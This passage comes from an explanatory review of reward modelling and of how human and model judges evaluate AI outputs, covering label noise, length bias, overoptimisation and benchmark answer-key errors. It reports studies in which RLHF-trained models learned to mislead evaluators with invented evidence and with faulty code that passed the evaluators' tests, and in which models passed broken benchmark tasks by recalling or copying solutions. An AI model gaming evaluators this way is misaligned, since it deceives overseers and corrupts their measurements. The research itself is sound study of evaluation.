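Their explanation treats each answer's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of all answers suits any given prompt, the data help the policy choose among about 2pM candidates and tell it nothing about the rest. The best of many normal draws exceeds the average by an amount that grows only as the square root of a logarithm, which gives

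gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

When σ = 1, p = 0.001 and K imposes no restriction, the limit is 2.0 for 3,000 comparisons, 2.9 for 30,000, 3.6 for 300,000 and 4.2 for 3 million. The gain never levels off, but each tenfold increase in data adds less than the one before.

Aouad and colleagues prove the same upper bound when labels contain random Bradley–Terry noise. The noise reduces the gain they can guarantee for a given dataset, but doesn't stop that gain from growing. Their formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the experiments and fitted noisy labels well. It fitted better than linear or square-root growth, but neither of those levels off, so the better fit doesn't rule out a plateau. The theory also assumes that a comparison provides no information about answers outside the data, whereas reward models are useful because they generalize to new answers. And because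 the gold model defines the truth, its labels can't contain systematic errors. The experiments support the view that random noise increases the number of labels needed, but don't test whether people's shared errors set a floor.

### Correcting noisy ratings with a few clean ones

Random errors are harder to correct when they are more common on some answers than on others. In *CleanRM* (2026), Pan, Yang and colleagues address this for single ratings, such as a thumbs up or down. For each answer x, let μ(x) be the chance that a truly good answer gets a bad rating, and ν(x) the chance that a truly bad one gets a good rating. The share of good ratings is then

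P(rated good) = (1 − μ − ν) × P(truly good) + ν.

The ratings reveal only the left-hand side. Suppose 60% of the ratings for one type of answer are good. This fits all four of the following explanations:

| Good answers rated bad (μ) | Bad answers rated good (ν) | Truly good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% |
| 0% | 60% | 0% |

As with the votes in Xing's analysis, collecting more ratings doesn't help choose between the explanations. Dawid and Skene's method can't help either, because it needs several ratings of each answer.

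CleanRM therefore uses a small set of ratings known to be correct. A neural network predicts the error rates μ and ν for each noisy answer, and the method uses them to convert the observed rating with the backward correction that Cai and colleagues applied to rewards. The converted ratings should resemble the clean ratings of similar answers. CleanRM measures the mismatch with optimal transport, which matches the noisy set to the clean set so that the total difference in content and rating is as small as possible. Training adjusts the predicted error rates to reduce this total. The reward model then trains on a loss corrected for those rates.

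The main theorem is that the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on clean ratings if the predicted error rates are exactly right and μ + ν is below 1 for every answer. The second condition excludes blind spots where a bad answer is more likely than a good one to get a good rating. A separate theorem shows that the predicted rates approach the true ones only if the matching works as intended and every group of similar answers contains both truly good and truly bad ones. Few datasets are likely to satisfy that exactly.

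Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training ratings clean and flipped some of the rest, at rates that varied between answers. The table gives R² on clean test ratings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Best rival without clean ratings | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
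| Best rival with clean ratings | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

A large part of the uncorrected model's error therefore came from how it used the ratings. Using a single error rate for all answers, instead of estimating separate rates, lost much of the improvement. But the best method that used no clean ratings also achieved most of the gain over no correction. CleanRM was also not the best on every measure. Its mean absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for a competing method that used no clean ratings.

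The better reward model also produced a safer chatbot. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, with CleanRM and 0.665 without correction. However, the "clean" ratings were the datasets' original ones, which for UltraFeedback came from GPT-4. CleanRM would learn to reproduce any mistake the original raters shared, so in practice the method can correct a systematic error only if the people who supply the clean ratings don't make it too.

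### Length and layout

Length bias is one of the easiest systematic errors to measure, because researchers can lengthen an answer without making it more correct. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA compared how often their two best reward models chose a short correct answer over different versions of an incorrect one.

| Incorrect answer | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---|
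| Short | 84.6% | 84.7% |
| Long | 59.8% | 78.3% |
| Long, with headings, bold text and lists | 54.9% | 76.7% |

The English and multilingual models were equally accurate when both answers were short. Making the incorrect answer longer lowered the English model's accuracy by 25 percentage points and the multilingual model's by 6. Adding formatting lowered their accuracy by another 5 and 2 points, respectively.

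Since the two models had the same starting point and training method, the difference must come from their data, though the English annotators may still have been right. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70% of the training pairs because it covers more of the question. Length then helps predict which answer is better, so a reward model can learn to rely on it even if every label is correct. Relying on length leads to errors when a test includes padded incorrect answers, or when a policy learns to pad its own answers. More labels on similar pairs may not correct this, but pairs in which the shorter answer is better would.

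Attempts to reduce the bias have had mixed results. Training on multilingual comparisons removed most of it. The NVIDIA researchers also trained models to write a critique before scoring an answer. On the hardest RM-Bench pairs, where the incorrect answer has the advantage in style, this raised accuracy from 71.1% to 72.1% with the English data but lowered it from 80.0% to 75.1% with the multilingual data. The reward models in *WorldPM* became less sensitive to style when trained on more forum data, so at least some of the bias in current models may come from too little training data of the right kind.

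### Optimising an imperfect score

A reward model's average accuracy matters less once a policy starts to exploit its mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) showed this using a gold reward model in place of people. As Aouad and colleagues describe, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, then levelled off or fell while the policy was still optimising the learned score.

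For best-of-n sampling, where a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, Gao and colleagues fitted the curve

gold reward = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when the KL divergence is 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. At a divergence of 9, or about 22,000 answers, the gain falls to 0.75.

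Random errors in the scores don't explain the fall in true reward. Suppose each score equals the true reward plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers raises the score by 3.5 on average but the true reward by only 1.8, because half the gain in score comes from error. The true gain keeps rising with more answers, reaching 2.7 with 10,000. For the true reward to fall, errors must become more common or more serious among the highest-scoring answers.

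*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains how training can lead to answers that the reward model misjudges. People compare answers from the starting model, but the policy soon writes different ones. Suppose answers about leases improve up to 300 words and then get worse, and the reward model can represent only a straight-line relationship between length and quality. If nearly all the answers in the data have 100 to 300 words, the best-fitting line rises, and adding more correct labels for similar answers won't change that. The policy then learns to write 800-word answers, which the reward model scores above the better 300-word ones.

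This meets the definition of an error floor, but it comes from the reward model, not the labels. The model can't represent people's preferences exactly, and it learns the best approximation for the wrong range of answers. A more flexible model with enough labels on long answers would learn the correct curve.

Collecting new comparisons of the policy's current answers would help, but it is expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead give the existing comparisons different weights. If π₁ is the starting model and πᵢ the current policy, a comparison between answers A and B gets the weight

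w = πᵢ(A)πᵢ(B) / (π₁(A)π₁(B)).

If the current policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write each of the two answers in a comparison, reweighting counts that comparison a hundred times. With enough data, the reweighted reward model becomes the best available one for the current policy. The error bound is proportional to the largest weight, W, and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so a W of 100 requires 10,000 times as many comparisons as a W of 1 for the same guarantee.

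The weights can become very large for long texts. If each of 200 words is 5% more likely under the new policy, one answer alone contributes a factor of about 17,000. The practical version retrains the reward model only occasionally. Without new labels, it still did significantly better than standard RLHF and direct preference optimization on summarisation and chatbot tasks, so some of the loss from over-optimisation came from how those methods used their existing labels.

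Another approach is to avoid answers whose scores are uncertain. Liu and colleagues choose the answer with the highest lower confidence limit instead of the highest estimate. If answer A scores 2.0 give or take 1.5, and B scores 1.8 give or take 0.3, they choose B because its lower limit is 1.5 and A's is 0.5. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best choice shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the model already has. That assumption rules out the kind of mismatch that creates the floor in Ackermann and colleagues' analysis.

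### Why the more accurate reward model may teach less

Accuracy on a fixed test predicts a reward model's performance well when the model only has to pick from a list of answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding. A model's score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

Reward model accuracy was a much poorer guide to results in reinforcement learning. Seventeen reward models were each used to train the same language model, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results, around 60. But some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped, because they had been built on a different language model from the one being trained. Results were also worse when the reward model had learned from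 different prompts from those used to train the language model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found, as Malik and colleagues report, that the results of RLHF depend on both the reward model's accuracy and how widely its scores vary among the policy's answers to the same prompt. Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher.

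For example, take a policy that writes a good or a bad answer with equal probability, and set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.05, as Malik and colleagues did. One reward model always scores the good answer higher, but only by 0.01. The best policy under the penalty then writes the good answer 55% of the time. A second reward model picks the wrong answer on a tenth of prompts, but separates the two by 0.2. Training on its scores produces good answers 89% of the time. (These figures are illustrative.)

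Multiplying the first model's scores by 20 would fix this example, but rescaling wouldn't help a reward model that clearly separates answers the policy never writes and barely separates the ones it does. Such a model could do well on a test with answers from many sources and still give this policy very little to learn from. GRPO partly compensates by dividing by the spread of scores within each group of answers, but when the true differences are small, this also magnifies errors in the scores.

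Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA found an even larger mismatch between reward model accuracy and the performance of the trained model. They used three reward models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

| Reward model | RM-Bench accuracy | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 62.4 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.8 |
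| An earlier NVIDIA reward model | 70.7% | 80.7 |
| English | 79.9% | 87.0 |

The most accurate reward model on RM-Bench produced the smallest improvement. Each reward model came with its own training prompts, so the comparison isn't a clean test of Razin and colleagues' explanation. Another complication is that a language model judges the answers on Arena Hard. The English reward model has the stronger bias toward longer answers, and if the judge has the same bias, some of the 87.0 may reflect longer answers instead of better ones.

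## What human evaluation of AI outputs can and cannot measure

Human judges can be biased in the same way as the language model that judges Arena Hard. Developers use people's ratings both to train systems and to decide which system is better, so people's errors affect both. Random errors mean developers need more ratings to compare systems reliably, while systematic errors can lead them to pick the wrong system.

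### Comparing two systems

Say that system B gives the better answer on 55% of prompts and system A on the other 45%. Raters pick the better answer 84% of the time, the accuracy that agreement among OpenAI's labellers implied if all pairs were equally difficult. B wins a rating when it is better and the rater is right, or when it is worse and the rater is wrong:

0.55 × 0.84 + 0.45 × 0.16 = 0.534.

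The measured win rate is therefore 53.4%. B's measured lead over an even split is 0.68 times its true lead, so reaching the same certainty takes about 2.2 times as many ratings (1/0.68²). To have an 80% chance of detecting the lead at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 780 prompts with perfect raters and 1,700 with these raters.

Extra ratings help most when they go to new prompts rather than ones already rated. A majority of three raters would be right 93% of the time, which cuts the number of prompts needed to about 1,050 but raises the number of ratings to 3,150. Repeated ratings are worth paying for when prompts are scarce or when the evaluator wants to know how often raters agree.

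A bias that raters share distorts a comparison only to the extent that it affects the two systems differently, and collecting more ratings does not correct the distortion. Suppose system B gives the better answer on a tenth of prompts, but system A's answers to them are so much friendlier that 84% of raters choose A. B's measured win rate falls from 53.4% to 46.6%, and a larger study would only make the wrong result look more certain. If friendliness won B another tenth of the prompts in the same way, the two errors would cancel and its measured rate would return to 53.4%.

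### Confident answers hide mistakes

People judge some qualities of an answer much better than others. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. A separate group gave each text an overall rating from 1 to 5. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

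Crowdworkers also agreed less on whether a text contained a factual error (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether it was a refusal (0.94). As an attention check, the researchers included texts that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rated these lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked them as less factual, although being under the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. A bad overall impression seems to have influenced their judgement of the details.

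In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then themselves checked 300 texts for each kind of error. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors overall, and more in assertive texts. The cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, yet crowdworkers reported more errors in them. An evaluator who relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that caution made the models less accurate.

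Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes which, since better answers may also sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are also an imperfect standard, but careful fact-checking is the part of the task that hurried crowdworkers are most likely to skip.

### When a model has learned to win approval

A model trained on people's ratings may learn to exploit these weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) by having people judge two small language models before and after RLHF.

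One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (nearly 4,000 words) by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers determined the correct answers to the questions from the verdicts of several readers who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

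The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model fitted to earlier judgements of similar arguments and once with one fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena. They rewarded the programming model when its code passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
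|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. A developer who tracked approval would have seen an improvement of 6 to 14 points that did not exist. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. (The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions don't explain the increase.)

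After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. The programming model's faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on those from before RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which shows that the flaw was in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

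The result applies most directly to hurried evaluation. Reading 4,000 words takes about 15 minutes at a normal pace, so nobody could have read a whole passage in three minutes. People with enough time supplied the answer key, so human judgement was good enough for the task under better conditions. Wen and colleagues did not test evaluators of different ability, and they rewarded programs using only a simulation of human judgement.

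### Newer models and expert raters

Both experiments used models far weaker than today's, and more recent evidence is less direct. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), a language model gave students feedback on their solutions to physics problems. Two human raters judged the feedback physically correct in 51 of 64 cases, but only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. In a comparison of 36 cases, students who received correct feedback rated its correctness at 4.3 out of 5, and those who received incorrect feedback rated it at 4.0. Only nine of these cases involved incorrect feedback, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to a full point. The students were also still learning the subject, so mistakes were harder for them to notice.

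Specialists can notice more than other evaluators, but they are harder to find and to bring back. *EuroExec* (2026) had experts evaluate leading models on business decisions that European executives face. The researchers consider human evaluation the best way to assess such open-ended tasks, but acknowledge that another group of experts would give different scores and that adding newer models becomes impractical once the original experts are no longer available. If new experts give a new model a higher score, the model may be better or the experts may be more lenient. Having them also rate some of the old answers would help separate the two explanations.

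Neither study was designed to measure whether RLHF makes experts approve more wrong answers, so it is unclear how far Wen and colleagues' result applies to specialists judging current models.

An evaluator's own errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time, and an expert misjudges one answer in ten at random. Out of 1,000 answers, the expert catches 45 of the 50 wrong ones but also rejects 95 good ones. The system appears to be right 86% of the time, and about two-thirds of the expert's rejections are mistaken.

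### Model judges

Because expert time is expensive, developers often have another language model judge the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed this as a cheaper substitute for human raters. The judge either chooses between two answers or scores one at a time. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports that model judges matched expert annotators 85% of the time on MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions.

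This agreement can hide a serious bias. Model judges tend to give higher ratings to their own answers, longer answers and answers with lists, and the order of the options affects their choices. If a judge assesses 85% of each system's answers correctly, its mistakes on the other 15% could all favour one system and all count against another. Two systems would then have to differ by more than 30 percentage points before the judge was certain to rank them correctly, but the best models often differ by only a few points.

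A judge can even reverse the ranking of models that are better than it is. For example, a judge whose answers serve as the key might be right on 84% of a set of yes/no questions. Model A is right on those questions and another 2% of the set, and model B is right on those and another 6%, so their true scores are 86% and 90%. But A matches the judge's answers 98% of the time and B only 94%, because a model is marked wrong whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by using GPT-4's answers to grade Claude Sonnet and invented, more accurate versions of it. With ten real models and a different judge, the order was badly scrambled but not fully reversed.

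### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of trusted human judgements to correct a large number of machine ones. Suppose a model judge approves 80% of 10,000 answers. Experts check another 500 answers and approve 72% of them, while the judge approves 81% of the same 500. The judge was 9 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is 80% − 9%, or 71%. In general,

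estimate = judge's average score on the large sample + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small sample.

If both samples are random and the experts are right, this estimate is correct on average, however biased the judge is. More machine judgements make the first term more precise, but the correction improves only with more human labels. When the judge's scores have little relation to the truth, the correction adds more noise than the scores remove. A refined version gives the scores less weight in such cases, so it does at least as well as the human labels alone.

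With the best possible weight and unlimited machine judgements, n human labels are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge, where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine scores of individual answers. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method can do better if it knows nothing more about the judge than these samples reveal.

The paper's main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated system succeeds at its task. For such a judge, ρ² is at most one half, so using it can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half.

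A judge's own errors limit how much human labeling it can replace. Suppose a system gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge is also wrong about 100 of the 1,000. The most informative such judge flags all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. Only half its flags are right, so people still have to check which flagged answers are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones (ρ²) is 0.44, so 500 human labels combined with its verdicts are as informative as 900 labels alone. A judge that approved everything would also be wrong about 100 answers, but it would provide no information.

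The saving in labels can be much smaller. For yes/no questions, if the new model is right wherever the judge is and also on some questions the judge gets wrong, the judge increases the value of the labels by at most 12.5%. A judge that makes fewer errors than the new model can save more. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

### When the factor of two applies

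The theorem's condition fits tests in which judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. It fits head-to-head comparisons less well, because even the better system may win only 55% of the time, far below the judge's 85% agreement. But the saving is similar. If the judge is equally accurate whichever system gave the better answer, the formula above gives a factor of 1.95 at 85% accuracy and 2.8 at 90%.

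Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible factor for various judges and models on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the factor slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but not for a more accurate model. Earlier studies had found similar limits, with gains rarely above 50%.

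The theorem also applies to people. If a crowdworker majority is less accurate than the system it rates, its votes can at most double the value of expert labels, no matter how many vote. As with CleanRM's clean ratings, this assumes that the experts don't share a blind spot.

Some later work avoids the limit by assuming more about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's true- and false-positive rates in the estimate. Suppose earlier tests show that a judge approves between 90% and 95% of correct answers and between 20% and 30% of wrong ones. If it approves 80% of a new system's answers, the system's true success rate must be between 77% and 86%, and finding this range requires no new human labels. But the range is wrong if the judge is easier to fool with the new system's answers, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much such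 rates can change for human judges.

Correcting for a known bias can make evaluation worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested methods that remove the influence of answer length from a judge's verdicts. These methods helped when length was unrelated to quality. In a set of summaries that people had scored, longer summaries tended to be better, and removing the influence of length made it harder to identify the best ones. The correction also hurt slightly on Nectar, a dataset where GPT-4 had ranked the answers, but it may have looked harmful there only because GPT-4 also rewards detail.

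The limit is also weaker when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys judges that carry out explicit checks before giving a verdict. Such a judge could be more accurate than the system it evaluates without being more capable overall.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Replacing raters with an answer key doesn't rule out human error, because people write the key. A wrong key is like a rater who makes the same mistake every time, so running the test again doesn't reveal it. In 2026, audits found errors in three leading benchmarks.

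FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that expert mathematicians wrote and checked. The research organisation Epoch AI runs it with support from OpenAI. Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors* reports that Epoch AI originally put the error rate at 7–10%. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026).

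SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to grade models' fixes for real software bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. In 35.5% of them, the tests required code details that the instructions never mentioned. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions had not requested, and 5.1% had other faults.

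OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate team of engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that a separate audit of the full set found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable.

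| Benchmark | Original size | Problems found faulty | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 350 | 147 | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 82 of the 138 audited | at least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public tasks) | 731 | 200 to 249 | 27–34% |

Three software experts checked each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, but at least 82 faulty problems remained.

### How a faulty key changes scores

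A faulty answer key distorts scores in the same way as the noisy ratings that CleanRM corrects. If a key rejects 30% of every system's correct solutions and accepts no wrong ones, a perfect system scores 70%. Systems that truly solve 90% and 95% score 63% and 66.5%, so the difference between them shrinks from 5 points to 3.5.

If no solution could pass the 82 faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified without inside knowledge, the highest honest score was 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9% after gaining only 6 points in six months. The faulty problems may therefore explain some of this apparent slowdown.

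Memorised answers can raise a score above the ceiling. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the instructions didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning included when the real software had added it. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. A faulty test like this gives a higher score to a model that has seen the answer than to one that solves the problem from the instructions.

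SWE-bench Pro shows signs of the same distortion. In eight months, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, which is about 587 of the 731 tasks. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, leaving 482 sound ones, so the top model must have passed at least 105 broken tasks. Overly lenient tests can explain about 69 of these at most, since the engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model must have passed at least 36 others by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering them or copying them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

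Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores across the board but left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's score on the hardest tier rose by about 10 points to 88%, so it had scored about 78% before the correction. By the counts on systems-analysis.ru, 19 of the 50 problems in that tier needed correction or removal. If all 19 had been impossible to get right, the maximum score would have been 62%. Many of the flawed problems must therefore still have allowed a model to reach the expected answer, so the share of problems with errors is a poor estimate of how many points a system loses.

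Audits can also miss one kind of error because of how they select problems. OpenAI looked at SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed. This is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it would rarely find tests that accept wrong ones, because models pass those. An evaluator who wants an unbiased error rate should also check a random sample of the passes.

### What a careful evaluator can report

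Evaluators can measure their raters' accuracy by mixing in answers whose quality they already know. If raters are right on 84 of 100 such answers, their accuracy is 84%, give or take 7 points. The formula used earlier to recover a reward model's true accuracy then converts the measured win rate of 53.4% to the true 55%. The uncertainty about the raters matters little here, since any accuracy from 77% to 91% gives a result between 54% and 56%. But the known answers must come from the systems under test. In the reading experiment, raters' error rate rose from 43% on the original model's answers to 58% after RLHF, so a check on the old answers would have overstated their accuracy on the new ones.

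It also helps to report how often raters approve correct answers and how often they reject wrong ones, instead of a single accuracy figure. For a system that is right 90% of the time, a rater who approves everything is also right 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging the two rates, which gives this rater 50%, the same as guessing.

Agreement between raters is worth reporting separately for each quality, as Hosking and colleagues did. Low agreement may mean that the instructions or the task are unclear, but high agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are accurate, because raters who all trust confident prose will also agree.

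Evaluations should report results by difficulty, because an overall average can hide a large improvement on hard prompts. For example, systems A and B might do equally well on easy prompts while B does much better on hard ones.

| Prompts | Share of test | B truly better | Rater accuracy | B's measured win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 50% | 95% | 50% |
| Hard | 20% | 75% | 60% | 55% |
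| All | 100% | 55% | 88% | 51% |

Correcting the overall 51% for the raters' average accuracy of 88% gives only 51.3%. Correcting the hard prompts separately recovers the true 75% on those prompts and the true 55% overall. Evaluators should decide which prompts are hard before looking at the votes, because an even split can also mean that raters missed a large difference. They could, for instance, judge difficulty by how long a specialist needs to check an answer.

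The correction is expensive where raters are inaccurate. If raters are right 60% of the time on hard prompts, the evaluator needs about 25 times as many ratings of those prompts as with perfect raters. Giving raters more time or hiring specialists could be a better use of the money. If that raised accuracy on hard prompts to 80%, the evaluator would need only about a ninth as many ratings as at 60%.

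## Whether other sources of information remove the limit

Developers can also look for information that doesn't pass through a rater. In the lease example, a program could search the document for every clause about notice, and a model that has read thousands of leases might expect a winter clause before it sees this one. Both sides accept that such sources can lower a floor on error, but they disagree about which sources count as new information and how much of the missing information they supply.

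### What an added signal contributes

Rodriguez Dominguez writes S_H for the human signal, S_M for a signal that a model generates and S_A for an auxiliary signal, such as a test result. The chain rule for mutual information splits what they jointly reveal about the target into three parts:

I(Y*; S_H, S_M, S_A) = I(Y*; S_H) + I(Y*; S_M | S_H) + I(Y*; S_A | S_H, S_M).

Each term measures only the information that a signal adds to the signals before it. A program that always repeated the annotators' verdict would therefore add nothing, no matter how accurate the annotators were.

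His Proposition 1 says that if I(Y*; S_A | S_H) is positive, the combined signals carry more information than human feedback alone, and the floor is no higher than before. He adds that the floor is strictly lower whenever the rate–distortion function is strictly decreasing over the relevant range. It vanishes if

I(Y*; S_A | S_H) = H(Y* | S_H).

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the target that remains after the human feedback, so the auxiliary signal has to supply all of the missing information.

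After one verdict from a judge who is right 75% of the time, 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. A program that settles one case in ten and returns nothing on the rest adds 0.08 bits and lowers the error from 25% to 22.5%. If it settled every case, it would add the full 0.81 bits and the error would be zero.

The claim of a strict reduction is too strong, because the proof shows only that a lower bound on error falls. A second judge of the same accuracy adds more bits than the program does and lowers the bound further, but the actual error stays at 25%, as the earlier example of two verdicts showed. An added signal helps only if it changes some of the learner's decisions for the better, and the learner has to combine the signals sensibly. In Rodriguez Dominguez's HumanEval experiment, the hybrid had access to perfect test results but did no better than a score for style.

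### Whether a model's own knowledge counts

According to Rodriguez Dominguez, signals from a model can reduce variance and correct some annotation noise, but they add no "fundamentally new information" about the target. His chain rule doesn't imply that they add none. It includes a separate term for the model's signal, I(Y*; S_M | S_H), which is zero only if the signal adds no information about the target beyond the human feedback. By the data-processing inequality, the term is zero for a model trained from scratch on the clicks. It can be greater than zero for a language model, which is also trained on statutes, textbooks and other people's leases.

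He could reply that people wrote all of that text, and he does count curated text as human supervision. But the human channel then carries far more information than the clicks, and a floor calculated from the clicks alone no longer applies. His experiments separate human from auxiliary signals differently again. On real preference data, the "auxiliary" signal was the log-probability that a small language model, TinyLlama, assigned to each answer.

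The definitions matter less than whether a model's earlier training can correct mistakes in its labels, and researchers can test that directly.

### A strong student with a weak teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a small model supervises a large one. They meant this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The experiment has three steps:

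1. Fine-tune a small language model on correct labels. This is the teacher, and its predictions on new examples become the weak labels.
2. Fine-tune a large language model on the weak labels. This is the student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on correct labels, to find the best it could have done.

They then calculate the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

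where the ceiling is the accuracy from the third step. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its teacher would recover none of it.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and pre-training the largest used about ten million times as much computing power as pre-training the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and predicting the human preferences that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

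| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% when the two models were closer in size | A chain of intermediate models, each teaching the next |
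| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Further training on the dialogues without preference labels |

The confidence term had the largest effect. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help everywhere, and it made smaller students slightly worse.

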